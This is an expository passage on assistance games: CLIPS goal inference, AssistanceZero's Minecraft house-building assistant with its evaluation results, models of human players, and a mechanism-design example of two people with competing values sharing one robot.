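The assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of the person's plan. If it has stood still so far and counts this as evidence, it will favour goals for which the person had planned no help, and so continue to stand still. CLIPS therefore updates its beliefs only on what the person does and says.

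Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which the person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 household tasks. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the true goal.

| Evidence used | Gems | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 74% | 63% |
| Words only | 55% | 37% |
| Actions only | 31% | 25% |

Plans based on only one kind of evidence, or on a literal reading of the words, took 1.26 to 1.68 times as long. In the gem puzzles, CLIPS's inferences about the goal correlated at 0.93 with the average judgements of 100 people. These people also chose how the robot should help, but none of them worked with it. The tests of assistance used a simulated person who followed a joint plan, much as CLIPS assumed.

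In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) study a much larger game, in which an assistant that can't see the design helps someone build a house in Minecraft. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Both players gain 1 point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 for each mistake.

A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero learns to predict the house and the person's next action separately, and uses these predictions to plan ahead. With the same simulated person, it built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or remove from 200 to 158.

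The assistant needs a good model of the person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two designed only to maximize reward predicted real players poorly and built much too fast. Models that copied recorded play predicted people well but built too slowly. They chose a model that combines copying with planning, which predicted almost as well and built at about the same speed as people.

They define the person's policy as depending only on the state and the goal, and cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal policy has this form. In the 2016 result, the policy can also depend on the robot's beliefs. This can matter when the state doesn't record past signals, because the person needs to know whether the robot has already understood. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models with a memory of earlier play predicted people better.

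In a test with real players, each participant built the same house alone and with three assistants. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness, an expert human 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate the expert 1.7. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or remove. The imitating assistant had only about nine recorded episodes of expert help to learn from, so its low score is weak evidence of how well imitation would work with more data.

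Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the rest. It learned this apparent response to teaching from a simulated person whose policy never changed. A fixed model of a person can therefore capture much of how people communicate if it resembles how they already behave. The experiment doesn't show how much more the pair could achieve if people also adapted to what the assistant could understand.

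### Several people with different aims

The case for teaching depends on the person and the robot sharing a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave to others the extension in which a robot maximizes the total reward of several people with competing aims. In that setting, a person can gain by misleading the robot, as the poacher did.

Suppose two people share the office-supplies robot. Ana values a paperclip at 0.6 and a staple at 0.4, while Ben values them at 0.2 and 0.8. If the robot knows this, it makes 90 staples, which are worth 36 to Ana and 72 to Ben, for a total of 108. If Ana convinces the robot that she cares only about paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips instead, which are worth 54 to Ana and 18 to Ben.

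A robot that always made 50 of each would give nobody a reason to exaggerate, but the total would be 100 instead of 108. This is a typical trade-off in mechanism design.

Even if both people are honest, the robot has to decide how to compare their rewards. If it doubled all of Ana's values, the new values would still fit everything she does on her own, but the robot would make 50 of each instead of 90 staples.
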